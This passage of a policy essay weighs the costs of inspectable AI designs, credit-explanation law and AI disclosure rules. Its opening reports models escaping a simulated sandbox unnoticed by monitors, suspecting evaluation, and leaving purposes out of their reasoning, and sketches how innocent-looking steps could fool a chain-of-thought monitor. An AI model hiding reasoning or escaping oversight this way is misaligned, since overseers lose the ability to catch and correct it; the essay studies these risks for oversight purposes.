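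However, Astra could not hide reasoning that a task required. In one test it had to solve a secret mathematics problem alongside its main task, and a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI therefore thinks undetected misbehaviour may be largely limited to what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

The essay disputes this with the example of a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still use it to write down train times, as long as the word "revolution" never appears. Similarly, a model could write out useful but innocent-looking steps and leave out their purpose. OpenAI's mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because the monitor knew what kind of hidden task to look for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also distinguishes whether a task needs written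 reasoning from what a monitor can learn from that reasoning.

In December, AISI found the same trend in several companies' models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could solve without any written working mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier result was about 6 minutes. The 40-minute figure may be too high, because AISI warned when Astra was released that the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

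AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Models also got better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but this remained difficult over tens of thousands of words.

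Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. In AISI's tests, the model wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Similarly, Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested in nearly every run of one evaluation. Even when no reward is applied to a chain of thought, it can change because the model expects someone to read it.

OpenAI attributes Astra's decline to greater intelligence, not to rewards on its chain of thought or changes in architecture. The essay gives two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation: the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested, and it was concentrated in areas where a model might have something to hide, such as destructive actions. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later OpenAI paper, gives some support to that doubt. It found that reinforcement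 learning and training on model-generated text can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Better prediction of ordinary text and some architectural changes also help a model solve problems without writing anything.

These abilities are only indirect measures of monitorability. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on what the researchers asked the models to control and which test they used. But OpenAI expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

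AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. OpenAI monitors Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, which still works much better than monitoring the reasoning alone. The company is also looking into monitors that read activations, and into training that encourages monitorability without teaching models to hide things. Prover-verifier games come closest to such training so far, but they work because researchers already know the right answers.

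## What inspectability costs in capability

Prover-verifier training made solutions easier to check but less accurate. Weight-sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute, and Steerling-8B scored several points below most models of its size. These drawbacks are measured in different units, so they don't show which method would be practical for a developer. Many can be converted, at least roughly, into extra training compute, and then into how far an inspectable model would trail an ordinary one.

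### Four kinds of cost

An inspectable model may perform worse than an ordinary model trained with the same compute, but its developer can often close the gap by training it with more. The performance gap and the extra compute needed to close it are therefore usually two measures of the same disadvantage, and adding them together would count it twice.

Besides training costs, the developer pays to run the model on every token. If a company spends $100 million training a model and $400 million running it, a 25% rise in running costs is as expensive as doubling the training compute. Weight-sparse models need extra compute for both training and running.

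The fourth cost is labour. Madsen and colleagues built a system to label more than a trillion tokens with concepts. They later tagged individual tokens in another 400 million to teach Steerling to respond to steering. Parts of the design were new and had no established settings, so the team tested options on models with about 1 billion parameters. The main training run used 320 chips for three weeks, or about 161,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost around $320,000, which is probably less than the team's salaries. A frontier developer would spend more on compute relative to labour, and could reuse a concept library once it had one.

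### From a loss gap to extra compute

In Guide Labs' ordinary next-token models, loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.06. If an inspectable model follows the same curve but its loss is higher by a fraction d, it needs

M = (1 + d)^(1/0.06)

times the compute to catch up. The exponent is nearly 17, so small gaps are expensive. A loss 1% higher takes 1.2 times the compute, 5% takes 2.3 times, 10% takes 4.9 times and 20% takes 21 times. In the other direction, a model that needs 100 times the compute has a loss about 32% higher at equal compute.

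This formula ignores irreducible loss, the floor that Madsen and colleagues estimated at 1.86 for these models. Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 2.5, which is 0.64 above the floor. For total loss to fall at the rate the formula assumes at that point, the part above the floor has to fall roughly as compute to the power −0.23. Closing a 5% gap then takes 2.1 times the compute, close to the formula's result. With 600 times as much compute, the ordinary model's loss would be about 2.0, and closing a 5% gap would take about 10 times the compute, because the gap would be a large share of the loss that training can still remove. The formula is reasonable near the sizes researchers have tested, but it may greatly underestimate the compute needed for larger models.

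Benchmark scores, such as those on which Steerling trailed its peers, don't convert this way because no reliable formula links them to compute.

### From extra compute to delay

Frontier developers keep getting more compute and learning to use it better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines the two as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If effective compute grows g times a year, a model that needs M times the compute arrives later by

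years = log M / log g .

At tenfold growth, a multiplier of 100 means a delay of two years and 1,000 means three.

Tenfold is at the low end of Epoch AI's estimates. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Its best guess for software progress is another factor of 10, so effective compute would grow about 50-fold a year.

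| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly software gain | Delay at 2.3 times | Delay at 100 times | Delay at 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | none | 6 months | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 2 | 4 months | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 5 | 10 | 3 months | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 | 50 | 2 months | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 2.5 | 10 | 3 months | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |

The software gain is much more uncertain than the growth in compute. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for compute, but an 80% interval of 2 to 50 for software, and its author admits that his guess might change from day to day. Other estimates differ just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several of about 3 or 4 times a year, while MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, finds 16 to 60 times in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*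 (2025). Even a software gain of 60 times a year would only reduce the delay at 1,000 times to 1.2 years.

The last row of the table shows what could happen if compute growth slowed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's total supply, which can't continue indefinitely. The capacity of newly sold chips grows only 2.5x a year. The delay in that case might be longer than the row suggests, because some measured software progress seems to come from methods that help more at larger scales. Slower compute growth would therefore probably slow software gains too.

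All but the first row also assume that an inspectable model benefits fully from better software. That is doubtful for a weight-sparse model, because much of the field's engineering is designed for dense ones. If none of the software gains carried over, needing 1,000 times the compute would mean a lag of more than four years.

A delay also means a gap in capability. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has been rising by 14 points a year, so a three-month delay equals 3 or 4 points. Its *AI software progress* page shows GPT-6 Astra 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026. A developer with a 5% loss gap would therefore be about one model release behind, which some might accept. A two-year delay would equal 28 points, and few customers with an alternative would choose the model.

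The formula covers only training. A model that costs 100 times as much to run stays expensive after training has caught up. Chip performance per dollar has been growing by 49% a year, and at that rate hardware improvements alone would take more than 11 years to offset the difference.

### Fixed and growing multipliers

If an inspectable model needs the same multiple of a conventional model's compute at every scale, it will stay a fixed time behind as long as compute grows at a steady rate. With a multiple of 100 and compute growing tenfold a year, the lag would be two years.

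The multiplier grows if the inspectable model's loss falls more slowly as compute increases. Suppose the loss of ordinary models falls as compute to the power −b, and that of inspectable ones as compute to the power −b′, where b′ is smaller. The multiplier then grows as

M ∝ C^(b/b′ − 1) .

With exponents of 0.060 and 0.055, the multiplier rises by about 23% for each tenfold increase in compute. The inspectable model's delay lengthens by about a month every year and never levels off.

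Real differences between designs can be much bigger. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. If a gap kept widening at that rate, the delay would grow by about five months a year. A developer who tested a design only at small scale could easily mistake such a widening gap for a small, fixed one.

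This is why Guide Labs' claim of a fixed loss in capability matters so much, but the smallest models probably distort its curves. For weight-sparse models, nobody has shown whether the factor of 100 to 1,000 holds at larger sizes.

### The methods compared

| Method | Largest size tested | Cost | Measured by | Not measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all weights zero | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, to train and to run | OpenAI's Gao and colleagues | Whether the multiplier changes with scale |
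| Few active neurons | Five layers | Layers about 2.3 times as wide when active neurons fall from 64 to 8 | Korznikov and colleagues | Anything but simple children's stories |
| Named concepts | 8 billion parameters | 4% of parameters; 51.6% on benchmarks against 57.8% for peers that used more compute | Madsen and colleagues | The same 8-billion-parameter model without concepts |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million parameters | 5–6% more training compute | Shilov and colleagues | Practical tasks; larger models |
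| Removable modules (GRAM) | 5 billion parameters | General performance near the baseline; up to 10% more active parameters in each MLP | Roland and colleagues | Practical tasks; repeat runs at the two largest sizes |
| Experts grouped by subject (EMO) | 14 billion parameters, 1 billion active | 0.4 points higher on MMLU, 1.9 lower on school mathematics | Wang and colleagues | Frontier-sized models |
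| Written instead of latent reasoning | 1 billion parameters | More tokens per answer, but about 6 points higher on school mathematics | Ferreira and colleagues | Problems that need thousands of tokens |
| Solutions a weaker model can check | GPT-4 family | Lower accuracy than training for correct answers alone | Kirchner and colleagues | Tasks without an answer key |

The table omits confessions because their main visible overhead is an extra report after each answer. Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward takes no extra compute, but the developer gives up whatever it might have gained by rewarding good reasoning steps.

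The methods in the table that need the least extra compute also expose the least. Gradient masking needs 5–6% more, a delay of about nine days at tenfold growth, but it only gives an auditor a part to switch off and doesn't explain how that part works. Weight sparsity comes closest to explaining the model's computation, but needs thousands of times as much extra compute as gradient masking. Named concepts fall between the two on both measures, although the extra compute they really need at 8 billion parameters is unknown. No method in the table explains most of what a strong model does with a practical amount of compute, and one that did would be a major advance.

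None of the methods that change a model's structure has a published test on anything close to a frontier model, so the small capability losses reported so far could still grow as models get larger.

### Where the cost can be close to nil

Part of Rudin's case for readable models is that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a set that large probably includes a simple one. Rudin's example is a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, calls it almost "magical" that accurate simple models exist for so many real datasets.

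The best place to test this is tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a variable, such as income or blood pressure. Explainable boosting machines, or EBMs, are additive models for such data. An EBM predicts with a sum

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … ,

usually with a few extra terms for pairs of variables. An auditor can plot each f as a curve and see exactly how income, say, affects the score. The usual competitors are boosted trees such as LightGBM, which add up hundreds of decision trees and are much harder to read.

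*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared both on 51 datasets hand-picked from more than 1,000. It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a method that leads another by d points is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent version of the ranking with many more methods.

| Ranking and settings | EBM | LightGBM | LightGBM's expected share of wins |
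| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, default | 1,202 | 1,206 | 51% |
| 2025, tuned and ensembled | 1,292 | 1,532 | 80% |
| 2026, default | 1,192 | 1,184 | 49% |
| 2026, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 1,411 | 71% |

With default settings, the readable model, the EBM, is no less accurate than LightGBM. When each model is carefully tuned and run as an ensemble of several versions, LightGBM wins most of the time. However, Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much, and the margins are fairly small. In the 2026 ranking, the best method on each dataset had on average 20.6% less error than the EBM and 17.1% less than LightGBM. This suggests that the EBM made very roughly 4% more error than LightGBM.

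In the 2025 tests, tuning the EBM took about three times as long as tuning LightGBM, but the finished EBM ensemble made predictions 13 times faster. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones that search for the simplest structure take much longer to train. They didn't test any opaque models, so their results don't show whether readable models are less accurate, but they cite an earlier comparison that found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

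The case that inspectable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones has weakened since 2025 because of a new kind of competitor, tabular foundation models. These are large networks that learn from huge numbers of mostly artificial tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training. The best one in Cheng and colleagues' ranking scores 1,957 and would beat the tuned EBM about 98% of the time. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also reports such models well ahead of CatBoost, another type of boosted tree. The EBM's error is perhaps 20% higher than the leader's. A bank might well accept this real loss of accuracy in return for a model it can fully explain to a regulator. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models compete best on small datasets.

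Results on tabular data show that readability doesn't always reduce accuracy, but they provide little evidence of how much it does so in language models. In a table, people have already chosen meaningful variables, and many of those variables have roughly separate effects. The effect of a word depends much more on the words around it. A model that adds up one term per word, regardless of position, gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same score. A tabular model also usually has to make only one prediction, while a language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step and use the same weights for law, chemistry and jokes. Rudin argues that simple, accurate models often exist, and they might exist for language, but decades of trying have not produced one.

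### What a developer might get back

A fair account would weigh any savings against the loss in capability. Developers might debug an inspectable model faster, pay less for audits and see fewer failures in use. In small experiments, researchers have measured some of the savings in debugging and auditing.

The clearest result for debugging is the error that Gao and colleagues predicted from their bracket circuit. Koh and colleagues' concept corrections and Ward and colleagues' removal of cheating are also encouraging. But nobody seems to have timed engineers fixing the same fault in an inspectable model and an ordinary one. Guide Labs' experience is not very encouraging. When Steerling's test scores fell during training, the team found the cause by comparing ordinary benchmark curves with the masking schedule, a method that would have worked on any diffusion model. The team had also seen several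 warning signs during the run but continued, expecting some of them to go away.

Removable modules offer the most concrete saving, because one GRAM training run can replace 16 runs on filtered data. This saves a lot of compute if a developer wants all 16 versions, but none if it wants only one. Smaller circuits should also make audits take less work. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit, but they did not time the same work on a dense model.

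The savings from inspectability would have to be large to offset the extra cost of training a frontier model. If a training run costs $1 billion, a 5% increase adds $50 million, which cheaper audits and one avoided disaster could conceivably repay. A model that needed 100 times the compute would cost an extra $99 billion, more than any saving on audits could cover.

The most valuable gain from inspectability would be fewer failures in use, but no one has measured that effect. Guide Labs' reduction in harmful responses was measured on a set of test prompts, not in customers' use. To measure the effect in use, a developer would have to give an inspectable model and an ordinary one of equal ability the same work for months and count the failures. For most of the work people now give to frontier models, no inspectable model is good enough for this comparison.

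## Whether inspection requirements would change how AI is built

A developer won't save enough from cheaper audits and faster debugging to justify a design that needs 100 times the compute. A government could change developers' incentives by making opaque designs more expensive to own than readable ones, but many inspection rules would not do this.

Suppose a readable version of a model costs $50 million a year more than an opaque one, and the law requires an audit of each of the six versions the developer releases in that year. An auditor who tests only behaviour runs the same prompts on either design and charges, say, $2 million per version. The developer pays $12 million whichever design it chooses, so the audit gives it no reason to prefer the readable one. Now suppose auditors must look much harder at any model whose computation they can't follow, which raises their fee for the opaque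 version to $12 million. The opaque design now costs $72 million a year to audit, and the $60 million difference more than covers the extra cost of the readable one. In general, the readable design is cheaper when

n × (A_opaque − A_readable) > D ,

where n is the number of audits a year, A is the fee for each and D is the extra yearly cost of the readable design. Owners of nonredundant bridges face the same arithmetic when they pay for hands-on inspections. A purely behavioural audit could still favour readable models if they passed more often, but nobody has shown that they would.

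Audit fees could plausibly determine whether a developer uses gradient masking, which takes 5–6% more training compute, but no fee would be large enough to justify spending an extra $99 billion on a weight-sparse model. A regulator can also impose delays. If opaque models had to wait four months longer for approval, a developer might accept the lag of about three months that comes with a 5% gap in loss, but it would not accept a lag of two years. Inspection rules are therefore most likely to affect choices where the readable option is only slightly worse, such as whether to loop a model's layers a few more times.

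### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have worked under a related rule for half a century. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to make lenders give refused applicants specific reasons. It wanted to discourage discrimination and help people correct mistakes in their records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers Regulation B, which sets out the details.

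The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, though the commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see why it matters. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice may say only "length of residence". The lender therefore needs an accurate list of the inputs that mattered most in one decision, which is much less than a readable model.

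A traditional scorecard makes this easy, because it gives points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
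| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 33 | 3 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Income | 25 | 22 | −3 | 29 | 4 |
| Age of car | 18 | 20 | 2 | 21 | 3 |
| Total | 78 | 102 | 24 | 97 | 19 |

With the first method, the two main reasons are payment history and length of residence. With the second, they are length of residence and income. So a lender has some choice over what it tells people even when anyone can read the whole model.

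### Explaining a model whose factors interact

Machine learning models are harder to explain because one factor's effect can depend on another. Suppose a model deducts 30 points from applicants who have both high debts and a short time at their address, but nothing for either alone. An applicant with both factors who would otherwise score 110 gets 80 and misses the pass mark of 100. Removing either factor would restore all 30 points, so each seems to account for the whole loss.

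One common solution is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. If f is the score, the value for debt is

½ [f(debt) − f(neither)] + ½ [f(both) − f(residence)] = ½ (0) + ½ (−30) = −15 .

Short residence also gets −15, and the two values correctly add up to −30. Fixing short residence would raise the score to 110, but an applicant who sees the −15 would conclude that it would raise the score only to 95, which is still a refusal.

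SHAP, a widely used post-hoc tool, relies on this kind of averaging. Sengupta and colleagues also point out that a model's builder can manipulate SHAP so that its explanations attribute decisions to harmless factors when those decisions depend on sensitive ones.

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

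On that reading, the duty is harder to meet with an opaque model. A lender with a scorecard can find the reasons for a decision by subtraction, while a lender with an opaque model needs a second tool to find them and evidence that the tool is accurate. The difference disappears if regulators accept any plausible list of reasons, because running an explanation tool such as SHAP takes little effort.

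### Whether the duty changed the models

The duty can't have created the scorecard, because Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, was already selling scorecards in the late 1950s. Clerks could add up the points by hand, which was probably reason enough to use scorecards. The duty may have helped them survive once computers made more complicated models practical, but their low cost and familiarity would have helped too.

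There is better evidence of an effect on neural networks. In 2018 Equifax, a large US credit bureau, introduced a scoring system called NeuroDecision, which it had constrained so that the network could produce usable reasons for a refusal. An ordinary network might raise a borrower's score as some input increases and then lower it again, which makes that input hard to cite as a reason. Under a monotonic constraint, an input can move the score in only one direction. For an input x₁ that should help, such as years at an address, the score must satisfy

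f(x₁ + d, x₂, …) ≥ f(x₁, x₂, …) for every positive d .

In this case, Equifax changed the model itself instead of only adding an explanation afterwards. However, this is one product, and the company had an interest in presenting it as easy to explain. The constraint also does not solve the problem of interactions. The 30-point deduction above satisfies the constraint, since lower debts and a longer residence never lower the score, but there is still no obvious way to divide the 30 points between the two factors.

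Lenders can also comply by attaching a tool such as SHAP to an unconstrained model, and there seems to be no public count of how many have chosen each route. The duty probably encouraged some constrained designs, but the evidence for a large effect is circumstantial. Lending is an unusually favourable setting, because readable models of tabular data are often nearly as accurate as boosted trees. A similar duty would be much less likely to change how language models are designed.

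### The credit rules in 2026

Federal regulators have weakened the pressure on lenders to meet this duty. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 guidance and 66 other documents, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation that advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it was limiting its enforcement to what statutes require. The withdrawal didn't change Regulation B or its commentary, so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

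The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in 2026. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists the amendment's subjects as disparate impact (liability for practices that harm a protected group without intent), special credit programmes and deadlines for data on small business lending. Refusal notices aren't on that list, but lenders with less exposure to disparate-impact claims have less reason to find out what their models have learned. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced that two organisations had sued over the changes in October.

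Bank regulators came close to a rule that would penalise opacity. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which described effective testing as "commensurate with model complexity and materiality". A bank that followed this would spend more on testing a complicated model than a simple one. However, the agencies promise not to criticise banks that ignore the guidance. They also exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't cover the models that are hardest to inspect. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, withdrew the previous guidance from 2011 and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. It said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

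The OCC published a separate framework for AI in November. The advocacy group Better Markets complained that it doesn't address models that refuse loans to creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), which is based on the group's own statement. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal and independent audits of lending models.

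From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This should help people whose records are wrong. But a list of inputs costs about the same to produce for any kind of model, so the requirement gives banks little reason to choose a readable one.

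European law requires more than a list of inputs. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a person must be able to understand which personal data the assessment used and how. The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied", and providing the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation isn't enough. A company with a scorecard could meet this standard fairly easily, but one with an opaque model could still try to meet it with a post-hoc tool. The effect on design therefore again depends on whether anyone checks that the explanation matches the model.

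### What AI rules ask of designers

The EU's AI Act seems more promising because it imposes design requirements. Articles 12 to 14 apply to "high-risk" uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to have "designed and developed" their systems in a suitable way.

| Article | Operative words | How an opaque system might comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12, record-keeping | "automatic recording of events" | Log inputs, outputs and errors |
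| 13, transparency | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | Supply good documentation, perhaps with a post-hoc tool |
| 14, human oversight | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | Provide a review screen and a way to stop the system |

Strict regulators could read Articles 13 and 14 as favouring readable models, because a person can hardly oversee a decision effectively without knowing its basis. But Article 13 is about interpreting outputs, not internal computation, and none of the three articles sets a tougher test for systems that inspectors can't follow. Sengupta and colleagues complain that industry has largely responded to the Act by training models to behave better, which leaves their internal logic untouched.

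The Act originally applied these articles from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sets the latest dates at 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, suggests ways to meet them. Its safety and security chapter gives transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. Signatories may choose that measure, but the code doesn't require them to keep a model's reasoning readable or to avoid architectures that would hide it.

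The main new commitments in the United States are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI), a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These terms cover a company's management procedures, and an auditor checking them would charge about the same whether or not the company's models are looped. That could change if the January standards required closer scrutiny of models whose reasoning is hard to read.

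### Reporting changes in architecture

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Redwood Research's three-part *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies could disclose about such designs.

The first is a regular, externally verified report on opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation between two readable steps. The report would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including unreleased research prototypes. Redwood includes prototypes because public understanding would otherwise lag behind new designs, and because an architecture is easier to abandon early. Companies would publish their method and preferably give each figure as a multiple of an open model's depth. Pachocki has given a similar figure, saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of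 GPT-4's. But nobody outside OpenAI has verified it, and GPT-4 isn't open.

Depth can miss some important changes. If one agent passes some of its stored activations to another, the two could communicate unreadably while depth barely increases. Redwood therefore also asks companies to say whether their agents exchange vectors or store shared memories as vectors. Companies could also, or instead, test how well models perform without writing out any reasoning. If a new method raised that ability much more than overall ability, compared with past trends, it would probably be shifting reasoning into a form people can't read.

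The second part concerns evidence about monitorability itself. Companies would publish their views and findings. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report publicly. This would happen perhaps every six months, and possibly also whenever a new design greatly increased depth in a near-frontier model.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow much more hidden reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies them, what evidence would show that one is still monitorable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like companies to reveal roughly how much of their research compute and staff goes into these architectures.

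Most of the proposal is disclosure, which takes about the same effort for every design. The extra review after a large increase in depth is the part most likely to influence design, because only a company that adopts a less readable architecture would have to undergo it. However, the proposal is voluntary and includes no penalties. A company could publish a policy that allows latent reasoning and then follow it, but critics would at least know about the decision before competitors had copied it.

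### Objections to inspection rules

Critics can reasonably worry that regulators would fix an immature technique in law. For example, both of the credit commentary's methods for picking reasons assume a separate score for each factor, and a lender may use another method only if its results are substantially similar. This approach suits a scorecard much better than a model in which factors interact. Requiring weight sparsity or a concept bottleneck would be worse, because neither works on a frontier model.

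It is safer to specify what an inspector must be able to find out and let developers show that a new design allows it. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) similarly asks companies, all else being equal, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". Redwood's proposal makes a comparable exception for companies that can show a deeper architecture is still monitorable. High measured depth should lead to closer inspection rather than a ban, because a model can have it while doing little hidden computation, as Redwood found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

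Developers in other countries might also ignore the rules and gain an advantage. Governments can partly prevent this by regulating use instead of development. US credit law binds the lender wherever its model comes from, and the AI Act covers foreign systems sold in the EU. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that buyers and insurers could add pressure by requiring evidence about a model's internal workings or using it to assess risk. These measures don't cover someone who runs an open model such as Kimi K3 privately, or a foreign company that keeps its best model for internal use. The objection is therefore very strong against a mandate that would set developers back by years, but weak against disclosure, which hardly slows research.

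Companies will say that disclosure exposes trade secrets, and Redwood concedes that its plan would involve sharing some intellectual property. But a single depth figure reveals little about how a company achieved it. The verifiers would not need to see an architecture, because they could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them. Interviews are weaker evidence than the design itself, however. The EU court dealt with the same problem in the Austrian case by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

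People may trust a readable design more than they should. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny and leave auditors falsely confident. Building the explanation into the model doesn't rule this out. Steerling-8B's contributions, for example, would add up exactly even if someone had swapped the labels. A rule that allowed lighter inspection of readable designs would make the problem worse, because auditors would look less closely at the systems people are most inclined to trust.

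Regulators could reduce this risk by making the lighter inspection depend on tests of the explanation. A developer might have to use the explanation to predict how the whole model will behave on new inputs, as OpenAI's researchers did with their bracket circuit, and report how much of the output it leaves out. Every model would still face the same behavioural tests, so a readable design would spare its developer only the extra investigation that an opaque model requires. If the tests of the explanation were too easy, the rule would reward developers for building models that only look readable.
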